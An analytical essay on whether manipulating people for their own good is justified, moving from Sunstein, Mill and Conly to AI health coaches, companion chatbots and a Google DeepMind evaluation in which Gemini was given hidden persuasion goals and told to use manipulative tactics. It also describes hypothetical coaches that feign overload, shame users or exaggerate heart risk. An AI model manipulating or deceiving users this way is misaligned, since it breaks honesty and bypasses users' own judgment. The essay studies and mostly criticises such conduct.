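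Sunstein's 2025 book, also called *Manipulation*, adds that even people who don't know best can learn from their errors. Sunstein makes this point about coercion but says it bears on manipulation too, and it may apply even more strongly there. If a man's wife openly pours away his whisky, he knows that she stopped him from drinking. But someone manipulated into a choice that turns out badly doesn't know whose mistake it was, so she is likely to learn the wrong lesson.

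In a chapter of that book, *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein compares some manipulators to thieves. Ben isn't much like a thief, since he gains nothing from the manipulation. But the argument from knowledge requires only that he know less than Ana about what is good for her.

It also creates a presumption rather than a ban. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, allows that officials shouldn't always defer to people's choices, since people may die early for something that wasn't worth it.

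### Why mistakes matter more when you manipulate

Someone who persuades can also be wrong about what is good for people, but the person he is talking to can catch the mistake. A made-up example shows how much this can matter.

An adviser wants a woman to make a change in her life that has a 0.8 probability of being good for her. If she makes it, she gains 10 units of welfare if it is good for her and loses 20 if it is bad. If she doesn't, her welfare stays the same. Manipulation gets her to make the change 90% of the time, whether it is good or bad for her. Honest persuasion works 60% of the time when the change is good for her but only 10% of the time when it is bad, because she can compare what he says with what she knows about herself.

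The expected gain from manipulating her is 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20) = 3.6. The expected gain from persuading her is 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4. Persuasion is better on average, although it fails far more often.

In this example, manipulation is better than persuasion only if the adviser is more than about 84% likely to be right. When his advice is sound, manipulation succeeds 30 percentage points more often than persuasion, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units. When his advice is unsound, it succeeds 80 points more often, for an expected loss of 0.8 × 20 = 16 units. If p is the probability that he is right, manipulation is better only when 3p is greater than 16(1 − p), which means p must be above 16/19.

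More generally, let G be the gain, L the loss, m the success rate of manipulation, and s and u the success rates of persuasion with sound and unsound advice. As long as m is greater than both s and u, manipulation is better when

p > (m − u)L / [(m − s)G + (m − u)L].

| Chance that the adviser is right | Expected gain from manipulation | Expected gain from persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4.5 | 2.0 |
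| 70% | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 6.0 |

This result depends on the example's assumptions, and people may be worse at spotting bad advice than the example assumes. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, the AI model that had to argue accurately was only about 2.4 times as persuasive when arguing against the theories, most of which were false, as when arguing for them. If the same ratio held in the example, unsound advice would persuade people 25% of the time instead of 10%, but the threshold would fall only to 81%.

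It matters more whether manipulation works as well when the adviser is wrong as when he is right. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. If manipulation succeeds only 30% of the time when the adviser is wrong, he needs to be right just 57% of the time. So this argument is much weaker against a default that people can easily reject than against Ben's stories, which worked on Ana even though she wanted to smoke.

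The stakes also matter, and in this case they favour Ben. If quitting would gain Ana 20 units when he is right and lose her 5 when he is wrong, the threshold is only 40%. Smoking is therefore a poor example for anyone who objects that manipulators know too little, because its danger is well established and quitting unnecessarily does fairly little harm. That objection is much stronger if Ben wants to frighten his sister out of a marriage or a change of career.

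### Manipulation as a last resort

If honest persuasion fails, that is some evidence that the advice was bad. This is a problem for manipulators who promise to try honest persuasion first and manipulate only if it fails, even though the promise sounds reasonable and defenders of Irving would probably insist on it.

In the example, the adviser starts out 80% likely to be right. Persuasion fails 40% of the time when he is right and 90% of the time when he is wrong. So if persuasion has failed, the probability that he is right drops to (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 64%. Manipulating her now has an expected value of −0.72, so he should leave her alone.

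Resistance to advice is evidence against it only if people resist bad advice more than good advice. If Ben urges Ana to quit smoking, and she agrees with everything he says but then lights a cigarette, he learns little about whether he is right. But if she listens to the figures on the risks and says she still thinks smoking is worth it, he should become less confident. In practice, people in his position often just get more frustrated.

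### Self-interest and condescension

Manipulators also have to estimate their own reliability, and they may overestimate it. Suppose a mother is 90% sure that her son would regret taking a job abroad, but she ought to be only 70% sure. Her confidence is inflated because she would miss him terribly. At 90%, manipulating him scores better than persuading him, by 6.3 to 5.2. At 70%, it scores much worse, 0.9 against 3.6. If she argued with him openly, he could make allowances for how much she would miss him, but he can't do that if she drops hints about her failing health and he never realises why.

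Mill had a similar worry that politicians allowed to protect people from themselves would use that power for their own ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as one of his two explicit arguments against paternalism. The mother's case is harder to guard against because she really believes she is thinking of her son's welfare and isn't using it as a pretext.

Even disinterested advisers disagree. Lichtenberg retells a story by William Simon, a lawyer who defended a Mrs. Jones after a minor traffic accident. She had to decide whether to accept a plea deal. Simon described the deal's advantages, then its disadvantages, and ended by saying that it wouldn't be "total justice". She was ready to refuse. A more experienced colleague then mentioned the same considerations, but put the disadvantages of a trial last and said slightly more about the remote possibility of jail, and she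 accepted the deal.

Both lawyers wanted to help Mrs. Jones, and neither seems to have been trying to trick her, but they can't both have been steering her the right way. If you knew only that one of two such lawyers was influencing her, you could put the chance that he was right at no more than about 50%, well below 84%.

The risk of error is probably greater when the manipulator lives very differently from the target. A woman whose electricity is about to be cut off is right to spend her last £40 of the month on keeping it connected instead of putting it into a pension, but a well-paid official may see her spend it and conclude that she is impatient. Sunstein points out in the New York Review of Books that people may focus on today because of their economic situation, age or values rather than bias.

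Condescension can make this kind of ignorance worse, because someone who already thinks poor people choose badly has less reason to ask why they chose as they did. When Michael Bloomberg was mayor of New York, he asked the federal government to let the city stop people from buying soda with food stamps. You could defend this on health grounds, but it would have overruled only poorer people's taste for soda. Mill shared some of this attitude. His principle covers members of a "civilized community", and he thought despotism could be a legitimate way to govern peoples he considered less advanced.

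### Whether the benefits arrive

Someone may know what is good for people and still fail to bring it about. The best evidence on this comes from tests of hundreds of nudges, though many nudges aren't manipulative.

In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined over 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. With an effect that size, if you compared a person who was nudged with one who wasn't, the nudged person would do more of what the nudger wanted about 62% of the time. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which makes nudges look stronger than they are. Mertens and colleagues estimated that if this bias is moderate, the true average is 0.31.

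In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data and found severe publication bias. Their corrected average effect was 0.04, which would lower the 62% to 51%. When they used only the most precise result from each study, it was 0.11. They conclude that no evidence remains that nudges work. This is a little too strong. In their main analysis, the data were about equally likely whether or not nudges have an average effect, and in the second analysis, they were about three times as likely if nudges do have one.

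Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections for publication bias and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They stress that the effects vary enormously. If the bias is severe, 95% of them lie within 1.00 of an average of 0.08, so some nudges would be very effective and others would backfire badly. Some of this spread may come from publication bias. They expect defaults to work more consistently than other nudges.

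Unpublished trials suggest that nudges work, but far less well than published studies indicate. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the complete records of two large American nudge units, which had run 126 trials on 23 million people. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that these nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for those in academic journals.

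These studies measure what people do, but people may do what the nudger wants without being better off. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung 2025) gives the example of a nudge that gets people to eat healthier food that they like less. Manipulation may also harm people whose behaviour it doesn't change. Suppose a frightening campaign gets 1.4 in every 100 people to make a change that benefits them by 10 units each, for a total benefit of 14 units. If the fear harms each of the 100 people by 0.15 units, the total harm is 15 units, and the campaign does more harm than good.

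Researchers have rarely measured such harms well enough to settle the question. The British experiment on nudging people who had refused, for instance, couldn't show that the nudge caused their unhappiness. Smokers may be a special case, because there is evidence that cigarette taxes make them happier.

Dung argues that weak nudges are harder to justify than strong ones, even though they may seem less manipulative. A weaker nudge does less good, but the objection to hiding it is just as strong. An official who hides a nudge from 100 people hides it from all of them, even if it changes the behaviour of only one.

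### Conly's defence of paternalism

Sarah Conly draws a different lesson from human error. In *Against Autonomy* (2012), she argues that psychologists have shown Mill was too optimistic about how well people choose. Many of us, for example, are overweight, owe too much money and don't save enough. She thinks people generally know what they want from life but often choose bad ways of getting it, so the government should correct how they pursue their goals and leave the goals alone.

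According to Sunstein's account in the New York Review of Books, Conly sets four conditions for paternalistic measures. The activity must conflict with people's long-term ends as they themselves see them, the measure must work, its benefits must exceed its costs, and it must do better than the reasonable alternatives. The costs include the frustration of people who lose the power to choose. She thinks New York's ban on trans fats meets these conditions and that a ban on cigarettes probably would too. She has doubts about restricting the use of food stamps to buy soda, because she isn't convinced that it would do much for people's health, and people really enjoy soda.

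Conly's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks Mill's argument rules out all paternalism. When the evidence is strong and most people share the goal, officials may well know better. But Conly is defending open coercion, and her conditions are easier to check when the paternalist acts openly. If the government bans trans fats, scientists can dispute the evidence and voters can complain. Ben has no comparable evidence about his sister, and nobody can object to his method while he keeps it secret.

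He also has trouble meeting the conditions. Ana had considered whether smoking was worth the risk, so he may be correcting more than her choice of means. And he can't show that his stories worked better than the figures would have, because he never tried the figures.

Sunstein's more general doubt is that means and ends are hard to separate. Someone who keeps putting off a diet may be failing at her own goal, or she may care more about good meals than about losing weight. Freedom to choose protects her if an official guesses wrong. In *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, Rizzo and Whitman think even Sunstein is too optimistic, and deny that behavioural economists have overcome the planner's lack of knowledge. The problem is worse when a planner applies one guess to a whole country, or a developer builds one into an AI system with millions of users.

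### A manipulator who is never wrong

Now suppose Ben is infallible. He knows exactly how much Ana enjoys smoking, how long she would live if she continued, and how she would weigh the two if she thought about it perfectly. He has no personal stake in her choice. He tells her the horror stories, and her life goes better by her own standards.

You can't criticise this Ben for being unreliable. In the worked example, an adviser who is certain to be right does better by manipulating (9 units to 6). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about Mill. His arguments from abuse and ignorance don't count against paternalism that succeeds, although many people think we have a right to make imprudent choices about our own lives.

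Mill could answer that Ana's good includes making her own choices, so it is hard to benefit her by bypassing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode". But an infallible Ben would take this into account and manipulate her only when she gained more than she lost by not deciding for herself. To rule this out, Mill would have to say that no benefit, even ten more years of making her own choices, could make up for the loss of one free choice.

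Most of us would still think it better for this Ben to use the plain figures if they worked as well. He also has less excuse for tricks than the ordinary Ben. If Ana knew he was never wrong, he could just tell her she would be better off quitting, and his word would be an excellent reason to believe it. If she didn't know, he could start by showing her his record.

The respect view explains this preference. An ordinary manipulator may insult his target by assuming, without good grounds, that he knows better. The infallible Ben has excellent grounds, so that part of the insult may disappear. But he still uses Ana's fear to get a result from her without letting her judge his reasons.

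The argument from error therefore can't replace the respect view, but it greatly affects when manipulation could be justified on balance. Someone who accepts the respect view might allow Ben to frighten Ana if that were certain to save her life. He would need a much stronger justification if there were a one in three chance that he was wrong, because he would be risking her life without asking her. She could object to that even if he turned out to be right.

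## AI systems that influence people for their own good

Some AI systems now try to get their users to live better than they would if left alone, as Ben tried to do for Ana. A system can do this without manipulating anyone, but manipulation may be easier, and its developers may not notice when it happens.

### Coaches, companions and agents

Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching the last mile*, analyse a chatbot for people who have had a stroke. After patients go home from hospital, it answers their questions, asks how they are recovering, and nudges them to take their medicine and do their exercises. Marsfeldt and colleagues contrast acceptable nudges with manipulative ones. The chatbot may ask a patient whether she would like to start her hand exercises now or later. It shouldn't tell her that she is failing her family if she skips them, make up a statistic that 90% of patients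 like her never do, or promise that her tablets will prevent another stroke. These would be cases of benevolent manipulation, since the exercises and the tablets are good for her. (The contrast is sometimes too strict. It also treats telling a patient to do her exercises without explaining why as manipulation, which is bossy but doesn't trick her.)

Other systems encourage people to stop using them. In 2025 ChatGPT began reminding users to take a break during long sessions. Telling users that they have been chatting for two hours is one of the most innocent ways to influence them. But if users ignored the reminder, a designer could make the chatbot display a false message that it is overloaded, or give duller answers after midnight so that people go to bed.

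Companion chatbots can influence people through emotion. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, describes a woman confiding in an old friend, a chatbot that reassured her when she lost her job. Klenk argues that such systems invite people to experience their output as if it came from someone with intentions, even if people know it doesn't. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman that it worries when she doesn't sleep. If someone she loves said this, their worry would be a relevant fact and would give her a reason to sleep more. As far as anyone can tell, the chatbot isn't worried, so its words affect her feelings without giving her that reason.

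An agent that books, buys and replies for a user can influence him without any such appeal. Suppose a man asks his agent for somewhere to eat. The agent assumes he wants to lose weight and lists only restaurants that serve salads. If he told it to do this, it is following instructions. If he didn't, he will think he has seen what is nearby. In Cholbi's terms, the agent has interfered with recognition, because a nearby burger bar never comes up as an option.

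### How these systems differ from Ben

If Ben is wrong about what is good for his sister, the mistake affects only her, but an AI system can make the same mistake with all its users. Suppose a million brothers each frighten one sister into changing her life, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong about what is good for her. About 100,000 sisters end up worse off. If one coaching system instead pushes a million users into the same change, with a 10% chance that the medical assumption behind it is mistaken, the expected number of people worse off is still 100,000, but there is a 10% chance that all million end up worse off.

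A company can also correct its mistake for everybody at once, which the brothers can't. But first it has to notice the mistake, which is harder if its users don't know that the coach manipulated them.

The system may also have much more information than Ben. With data on a user's heart rate, sleep and shopping, it may assess her health more accurately than she does, which would weaken Mill's objection that outsiders have to rely on general presumptions. But the same data could also show that she agrees to almost anything when she is lonely.

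Ben only wanted his sister to be healthier, whereas a company usually wants to be paid. The company loses a customer when a user gets fit and deletes the app, so a coach that began by getting people to exercise may end up getting them to open the app. Companies can also claim authority they haven't earned. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a count of 1,055 customised health chatbots, of which 59% presented themselves as medical experts, such as doctors or therapists. As of September 2024, none had approval from medical device regulators in the EU, the United States or Australia.

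### Manipulating without meaning to

It is also often unclear whether anyone intended an AI system to manipulate people. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells her she should be ashamed of a meal she ordered. Perhaps nobody at the company wanted to shame her. In that case, if manipulation requires intending to trick someone or to make her feel emotions that don't fit the situation, and the assistant has no intentions, then nobody has manipulated her.

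Klenk avoids this result by defining manipulation as indifference. He used to call it carelessness, but manipulators can plan carefully. On this account, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the influencer didn't choose the method to reveal reasons to the person. Software can aim at an effect in the sense that a thermostat aims at 20 degrees.

Automated testing could lead an AI system to manipulate people. Suppose a company's AI coach writes two messages about exercise and sends each to 10,000 users. The first gives the plain figures, and 18% go for a walk. The second exaggerates the danger of inactivity, and 21% do. The software then sends the second message to everybody, though no employee has read it. On Klenk's account, the message is still manipulative because the software chose it for getting people to walk, whether or not it showed them why they should.

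That seems right, but if the plain figures had won, the software would have chosen them for the same reason, so the account seems to imply that accurate, relevant information can be manipulative too. This is harder to believe, at least if we are judging the message and not the company. Klenk suggests checking for indifference by comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. The plain figures pass this check. The company could also let the software choose only among messages that an honest adviser might send. The aim of informing people would then partly explain why the winning message was chosen.

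Klenk also acknowledges the risk that every generative AI system might be manipulative on this account, since perhaps none of them care about reasons. The account would then not help tell a good health coach from a bad one. It is more useful for judging what a company trains and tests its system to do. A company that rewards its coach only for the number of walks users take trains it to be indifferent to everything else, including whether users understand why they are walking.

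### What the experiments found

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and tested the company's model Gemini 3 Pro. Participants first gave their view of a public policy, a pair of investments or a pair of health supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the subject with the model for at least five rounds.

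The model always had a hidden goal of bringing people round to one side. In half of the conversations, the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. In the other half, they told it to use particular manipulative tactics. The table shows how many of the people who started out leaning the other way changed sides:

| Subject | Read cards | Model told to persuade | Model told to manipulate |
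|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For policies and investments, the model changed more minds than the cards did, but telling it to manipulate people made no significant difference. It did for health, where the manipulative version beat both the cards and the version that was only told to persuade.

The effect, which might encourage someone designing a manipulative health coach, was on what people said they preferred. When participants could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement they had chosen, 11% did so after the manipulative conversations, compared with 10% in each of the other groups, which is not a significant difference. The supplements were also fictitious, and each had a drawback. One sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes but left many users groggy the next morning,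 and the other was slower but gentler. So the experiment can't show whether manipulation makes anyone healthier.

People who discussed supplements with the manipulative version of the AI system rated it more helpful than the ordinary one (3.16 against 2.71 out of 5). They also agreed more strongly that its priority was helping them decide well (2.99 against 2.73). A company that relies on satisfaction ratings to catch manipulation may therefore miss it.

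To see how often the model used manipulative tactics, Akbulut and colleagues had another AI model check the conversations about policy for eight of them, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they didn't. In simulated conversations, the figure was 22.3% for a model told only to persuade and 1.9% for one told to help the other person decide. So a developer who gives a model a goal for the user, and says nothing about manipulation, may get some anyway. (These percentages are approximate. On a set of difficult examples, the checking model matched human judgments only 57% of the time.)

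The researchers use "appeal to fear" to mean exaggerating a real danger or inventing one, which is close to what Ben did. In the policy conversations, people who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds. The model may have turned to these appeals when someone was already resisting, so the finding doesn't show that they backfire, but it gives designers little reason to assume that fear works. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States in most comparisons, so a company can't assume that a coach tested in London will affect people in Delhi in the same way.

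In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported a larger study of political persuasion, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the amount of factual information the model supplied mattered most, and tailoring messages to the individual had only small effects. An earlier study of messages matched to people's psychological profiles found that tailoring helped significantly, perhaps because it defined tailoring differently. Hackenburg's team also found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The models made more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. If the same is true of health, a company that trains its coach to be as persuasive as possible may end up with one that misleads people, even if the company never mentions fear and nobody asks the coach to mislead.

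### What developers and the law forbid

Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulative tactics always involve a "process harm", even if nobody changes their mind. Defenders of the harm view wouldn't call this harm, because a failed tactic may leave nobody worse off. Akbulut and colleagues object that the tactic tries to subvert people's ability to deliberate, and this objection is closer to the autonomy view.

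Some developers' rules also focus on the method of influence. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses, and even white lies. These rules apply whether or not the user would be worse off, so a Claude model that followed them couldn't do what Ben did. The constitution also tells Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing, but treats paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. This closely resembles the respect view, which allows you to care how someone's life goes but limits what you may do about it.

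The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, for instance by psychological manipulation or by hiding relevant facts. It also instructs models to support users' relationships with other people and not to encourage emotional reliance on the model. The rule about steering resembles the autonomy view, while the rule about reliance seems to be at least partly about welfare. Any rule against a model pursuing its own agenda raises the question of whether a user's health counts as one, since Ben would have said that his only agenda was Ana's good.

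The European Union's AI Act is much closer to the harm view. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions that must all hold before the ban on manipulation applies. Someone must market, supply or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she otherwise wouldn't have made. This must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or to others.

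If an AI system did exactly what Ben did, it would arguably meet every condition of the ban except the last. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, lists systems that use subliminal techniques to encourage healthy choices as unlikely to cause significant harm. The ban therefore does not cover a method that people surveyed by Niker and colleagues found more objectionable than giving reasons.

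The reasons behind the ban are broader than the ban. According to the guidelines, the ban protects human dignity and is meant to stop AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". This concern resembles Kant's view, and it applies to Ben as much as to a swindler. But a law can reasonably be narrower than the moral concern behind it. Companies that break this one risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the European Commission says the prohibitions should be read narrowly because the penalties are so severe.

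Meaning well is not a defence if significant harm results. According to the European Commission's *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the Act, the ban can apply even if the company intended no harm, and harms that build up over time also count. Under the guidelines, the ban also covers systems that learn to manipulate by themselves. This could matter for well-meaning AI coaches because they can reach so many people. Marsfeldt and colleagues point out that advice to be active and eat healthily can be wrong for someone with anorexia. If a coach frightened a million people into exercising and this seriously harmed one in a thousand, it would harm 1,000 people, even if the rest became much healthier.

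Under the recital, the ban also shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards. The recital gives explicit consent as an example of what those standards may require. This exception is less like the harm view, because it depends partly on whether the patient, or her legal representative, has agreed.

Marsfeldt and colleagues present manipulative messages like the one about failing your family as grounds for excluding a chatbot under the Act. If they mean that any such message would be illegal, they go too far, because the message must also be likely to cause significant harm. Other laws may still apply. A coach designed to help stroke survivors recover would probably count as a medical device, and its maker would have to show that it is safe and effective. If the same coach told the general public that a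 daily walk is good for them, its maker would usually not have to meet that requirement. Steering patients towards a particular brand could also break European consumer law.

### Building systems to promote flourishing

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules against manipulation and harm aren't enough. The paper, whose contributors include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for AI systems that remain safe but also actively support human and ecological flourishing, in ways that users choose for themselves.

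Laukkonen and colleagues compare AI safety to psychology in the twentieth century, when psychologists became good at treating mental illness but had less to say about what makes a life go well. A chatbot can likewise obey every prohibition and still flatter its users or waste their time. Developers can forbid these faults one by one, but often only after the faults have done some damage. Laukkonen and colleagues think it might work better to give systems something good to aim at, so that many faults never arise.

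Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has an exam at nine, then at three in the morning asks for a tenth episode of an interactive story. A chatbot designed only to avoid forbidden outputs will write the episode. A better one would mention the exam first. The first chatbot makes the same mistake as the host in Marcia Baron's example who lets a drunk guest drive home. More than a billion people use AI systems every month, so even a system designed without regard for their good will affect how they live.

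Laukkonen and colleagues raise the objection that this invites paternalism on an enormous scale. They warn that a system could contain hidden assumptions about the good life, push users towards a narrow set of values, and present this as kindness. They respond by distinguishing "consented guidance", where a user authorises the system to help her act in line with her deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", where somebody else picks the goals or enforces them on her behalf. They also want many legitimate bodies to oversee such systems, so that no single company or government decides what flourishing is.

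This responds well to the worry about whose goals the system promotes, but less well to the worry about its methods. A user who authorises a coach to help her get fit hasn't authorised it to lie to her. Klenk notes that some people may willingly adopt health assistants that manipulate them, and leaves open whether that would be legitimate. A clause buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough consent, and such manipulation is easiest to defend if the user has switched on a clearly labelled setting and can switch it off again.

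A second difficulty is measurement. To train a system to promote flourishing, developers need some sign that it is succeeding, such as how satisfied users say they are with their lives. But a system trained to raise reported satisfaction may learn to reassure people instead of helping them. It would then take no more account of their reasons than a system trained to sell them shoes. Sunstein's doubt about separating means from ends also applies, since the user with the exam may have decided that the story matters more to her than the grade. If the chatbot mentions the exam and she tells it this, it should write the episode.

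Many people will also never choose goals, so the developer will have to pick a default. Laukkonen and colleagues allow that some users may want a system that simply follows instructions. Following instructions seems the safer default for adults, perhaps with a reminder about the exam, because a user can easily ask for more guidance but may not notice guidance she never asked for.

### A coach that exaggerates a risk

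Suppose Nadia, who is 52, has told a coaching app that she wants to be more active. Her chance of a heart attack in the next ten years is 4%, and regular walking would reduce it to 3%. After the app tells her that her heart is in serious danger and that skipping today's walk could be the mistake that kills her, she goes for a walk.

Some political theorists judge influences like this with a hypothetical disclosure test. You write down what the influencer would say if he honestly gave all the relevant information, including why he chose this method. You then ask how embarrassed he would be to say it, and whether the person he influenced would feel manipulated on hearing it. The theorists designed the test mainly for silent nudges, such as where a cafeteria puts its salads, but it also helps show how manipulative a message is.

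An honest disclosure to Nadia would read roughly like this: "Your risk is 4%, and walking would bring it down to 3%. We told you that you were in serious danger because people who read that walk more." Few companies would want to send that. Nadia would probably feel manipulated, even though she wanted to walk and is glad she did. The disclosure would embarrass the company and also contradict what the coach had told her.

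Other messages do better:

| What the coach tells Nadia | What it would have to disclose |
|---|---|
| Being inactive raises her risk by a third | That this means 4% instead of 3% |
| She wanted to walk today, and it will be dry until four | That it wrote at three because she often agrees then |
| Her risk is 4%, and walking would reduce it to 3% | Hardly anything |

The first message is true but leaves out the same kind of fact as the warning about a tiny risk of heart disease tripling. The second relies on timing, but most people wouldn't mind learning that. To do more than inform her, the coach could suggest a ten-minute walk instead of an hour, or offer to arrange one with a friend.

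The test has limits, because a shameless company won't be embarrassed by anything, and a grateful user may forgive a trick that she would have refused beforehand. With AI systems, the company also may not know why its coach wrote what it did. It could then honestly disclose only that software produced the message and that it got 3% more people to walk, which would be embarrassing in its own way. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports that the Commission's guidelines describe lawful persuasion partly as explaining what the system is for and how it works, which a company can't do if it doesn't know.

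The test also measures only how manipulative a message is, and a manipulative message might still be justified. Suppose the exaggeration gets 30% of users walking regularly and the best honest message gets 25%. With a million users like Nadia, 50,000 more people would walk regularly. Each would have a 1 percentage point lower risk of a heart attack over ten years, so the exaggeration would prevent about 500 heart attacks in that time. Someone who thinks manipulation is pro tanto wrong still has to weigh that benefit against the wrong of manipulating people.

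The company would need to show, however, that the advantage is real and that no honest message could match it. Ben could plead that he had only one sister and one chance to persuade her. A company can test dozens of honest messages in a week and ask its users which methods they would accept, so it has much less excuse for using the frightening one. It should also consider that if Nadia works out that the coach exaggerates, she may ignore it when it detects a real problem with her heartbeat.
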